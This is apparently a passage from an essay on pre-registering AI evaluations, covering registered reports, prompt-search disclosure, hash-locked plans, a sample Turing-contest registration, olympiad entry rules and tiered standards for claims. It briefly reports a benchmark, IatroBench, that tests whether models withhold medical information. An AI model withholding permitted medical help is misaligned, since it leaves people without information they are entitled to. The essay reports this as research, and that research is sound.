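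Psychologists have a stricter form of pre-registration called the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary articles. Less selective publication is a plausible reason for the difference, as they suggest. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they doubt, such as old findings they want to retest.

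Registration alone has a weaker record. Psychologists matched 193 pre-registered studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar unregistered ones and found almost the same share of positive results in each group (69% and 68%), though the registered studies had larger samples. In cancer research, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered drug trials favoured the new drug as often as unregistered ones. Researchers also ignore the rules. *Registration quality and availability of publications for clinical trials in Germany* found that only about 59% of trials were registered before they began.

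With a registered report, unlike plain registration, the journal also promises to publish the study whatever it finds. In a contest, the organiser would promise to publish every entrant's score. The contrast suggests that this promise is probably worth more than a detailed plan without it.

### Proposals in machine learning

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that AI experiments need pre-registration more than experiments on people do, because repeating one takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to its opposite, so a researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by reporting an experiment that was actually run.

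Researchers using Vaccaro's template report the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the limits on computing and retries, and the rule for handling unusable answers. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Trying fifteen prompts is acceptable, but readers should be told, because the researcher may have kept the fifteenth for giving the expected result. Jones and Bergen addressed this problem in their pre-registered Turing tests by retesting the chosen prompts with new judges.

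Researchers can register a test before the model exists, which prevents them from tuning the settings to it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 it registered the data, the configurations, the exclusion rules and a definition of which future models would count. Six later models qualified. The paper treated the first as the real test and the rest as exploration.

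A registration also has to be hard to change without anyone noticing. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes locking the plan with a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters a single character. The researchers published the hash with the plan, and their software recalculated it at every update. If they found a mistake in the plan, they left the original in place.

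Departures from a plan are fine if readers can see them. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models withhold medical information, includes a table comparing the registered analyses with the ones it ran. It had registered a plan to exclude empty answers, but then scored GPT-5.2's empty answers as serious harm. The table shows that under the original rule, five of six models met the criterion and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). Without the registration, outside readers would not have known that the scoring of empty answers mattered.

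### A registration for a conversation contest

The registration below is for a contest like the one in London in 2014, with five programs. It fits on a page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Public registry, four weeks before the event. Later changes appear next to the original |
| Claim | In five-minute conversations, judges mistake the program for the human in more than 30% of tests |
| Programs | Five, named here. Each team deposits a final copy a week before the event |
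| Earlier tries | Each team lists its previous contests and the number of versions it has tested on people |
| Judges | 240 members of the public who have never talked to any of the programs |
| Hidden humans | 240 adults who are fluent in English and answer as themselves |
| Conversation | Five minutes with both partners at once, on any subject. Software delays all replies equally. Judges can reread both conversations before deciding |
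| Verdict | The judge must pick one partner as the human. "Unsure" is not an option |
| Threshold | At least 90 of a program's 240 judges pick it as the human |
| Exclusions | Only tests with a technical fault, which staff record before they see the verdict. A new judge repeats the test |
| Publication | All five scores with 95% confidence intervals, all verdicts and all conversations, on the day of the announcement |
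| Wording after a pass | "Judges took [program] for the human in [number] of 240 five-minute tests, more often than Turing's forecast of 30%" |
| Wording after a fail | "Judges took [program] for the human in [number] of 240 tests, too few to show that it beats 30%" |

A program with a true rate of 30% would convince at least 90 judges less than 1% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would do so about 80% of the time. With five programs, the chance of any undeserved pass is below 4%. Each group of five judges, five humans and five programs rotates so that everyone meets everyone once, so no program's score depends on a single unconvincing human. The organisers would need 48 such groups, compared with six in London. They could run the contest online, as Jones and Bergen did for more than a thousand games.

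Neither wording includes "passed the Turing test". To use that phrase, an organiser would have to register a test of whether judges can tell the two apart at all, with 50% as the standard.

Under this registration, the University of Reading could not have made its 2014 announcement. With only thirty judges, the pass mark would have had to be at least fourteen, and Eugene Goostman would probably not have fooled even ten. Three judges preferred it to the person. If the seven who gave both the same mark had had to guess, Goostman would have gained three or four of them on average, and the chance of gaining all seven is 1 in 128. The university could have announced that Goostman came first of five and fooled about six or seven judges out of thirty. (Judges who knew they had to choose might have asked better questions, so this is only an estimate.)

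Registration alone would not have prevented the claim. The organisers could have registered thirty judges, a 30% threshold and a rule that "unsure" counts in the program's favour, and Goostman would have passed under those rules. But registration would have let Shieber object to the threshold before the event, when the organisers could still change it and the press had not yet reported a milestone.

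### What an olympiad entry needs

Proofs are easier to judge than conversations, so an olympiad registration is mostly about the entrant's methods. It should have these parts:

1. The organiser publishes a list of AI entrants before the exam and every entrant's score afterwards, with withdrawals marked as withdrawals.
2. The entrant fixes the model and harness before the exam and publishes a hash of both.
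3. The entrant states its tools, any hints or collections of past solutions, and the most computing power it will use.
4. The entrant states how many solutions the system will write for each problem and how it will choose one.
5. Nobody at the company touches the system between receiving the problems and submitting the answers.
6. The organiser sets the deadline and accepts one submission per problem.
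7. Coordinators mark the proofs with the official marking scheme, without knowing whose they are.
8. The system attempts the paper a second time, and the organiser publishes both totals.
9. All companies announce at the same agreed hour, after the students' ceremony.

The reported terms of the 2026 olympiad covered the deadline, the ban on human help and the marking by IMO graders. Of the items they did not cover, a list of entrants matters most, because without one a low score can be left out unnoticed.

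### Objections

Contest rules are only a partial registration. They are public and come before the test, which some organisers will say is enough, and for Kaggle competitions it largely is. Vaccaro agrees that fixed test sets and standard measures leave researchers much less room to choose. London's 30% threshold was also known beforehand, as it had featured in coverage of the 2012 contest. But rules bind the organiser and cover little of what an entrant will announce, and they can change. ARC Prize revised its human baseline three weeks into the ARC-AGI-3 competition. It had good reasons and published a dated notice, but a registry would have kept the two versions side by side.

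A more difficult objection is that a fixed set-up makes new models look worse than they are. OpenAI, for example, almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings. An organiser who registers last year's harness may therefore measure the harness rather than the model. Organisers can address this by registering a rule for choosing settings, such as "the provider's documented defaults on the day of release", rather than the settings themselves. They can also run a second, unregistered test with better settings and label it as exploratory, so that readers get both scores and know which one came from a search for better settings.

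Companies won't publish the details of an unreleased model, and they shouldn't have to. A company can write the details down, publish only a hash of the document and reveal the document later. The hash proves that the company didn't change the document, but not that its contents were true. A company could still lodge ten sealed plans and reveal only the one that worked, so a registry has to show how many plans each company has lodged. The organiser's secrecy can also distort a test. Land's system had to avoid services that keep data when it ran on ARC Prize's semi-private tasks, and Land reports that this lowered its accuracy.

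Writing a registration takes a few hours, but verification can be expensive. When ARC Prize changed its prompt in June 2026, it did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. ARC Prize refunds outside developers up to $2,500 for a verified high score, which would cover only a small part of the cost of a run like Astra's. Such costs justify verifying few results, but not leaving out the harness or the number of tries, which entrants already know.

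The best objection to strict verification is that big claims tend to come true anyway, but later success confirms only the trend, not the original result. Machines did become better than people at chess, and a year after the disputed gold medals of 2025, two companies had full marks under the IMO's own arrangements. Anyone who had waited for perfect evidence would have been late to notice what AI could do. Still, the o3 model that OpenAI released in 2025 scored lower on FrontierMath than the company had announced the previous December, even though later models did far better. People who choose a supplier or write a safety rule have to judge the system available now.

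### Lighter and heavier standards

Full registration would be excessive for an exhibition match, and a press release is not enough for a safety decision. The standard should depend on what people will do with the claim:

| Use of the claim | What to require |
|---|---|
| Entertainment, or a first report of something new | The harness, the number of tries, the graders and the person who chose the result |
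| Comparing or buying models | The same, plus an outside test of all the models under one set of conditions, with uncertainty intervals |
| Awarding a prize or a "first" | Registered rules, hidden tasks, a full list of entrants and a check before the announcement |
| Decisions about safety or law | All of the above, plus repeated runs by an outside body and publication of every result |

The measure in the first row takes almost no effort, and companies could extend it to corrections. TNW reports that after OpenAI altered several published scores on Astra's launch day, Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggested that companies should have to say what changed whenever they revise a figure. Delaying a prize does little harm, and the Clay Institute's two-year wait is an extreme example. Buyers can't wait that long, so a quick outside test with a wide uncertainty interval is more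 useful to them than a perfect one next year.

Tests that inform safety decisions need one more rule. Most of the contests here risk announcing an ability that a system doesn't have, but when a regulator wants to know whether a model can break into computer networks, missing a real ability is the worse mistake. A weak harness, a low spending limit or a single run makes that mistake more likely. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the puzzle games would have been falsely reassuring if the games had tested a harmful ability. For safety tests, the registration should commit the tester to a serious attempt to get the model's best performance, using the provider's own features and several tries. It should also state in advance how much effort is enough before anyone may report that the model can't do the task.
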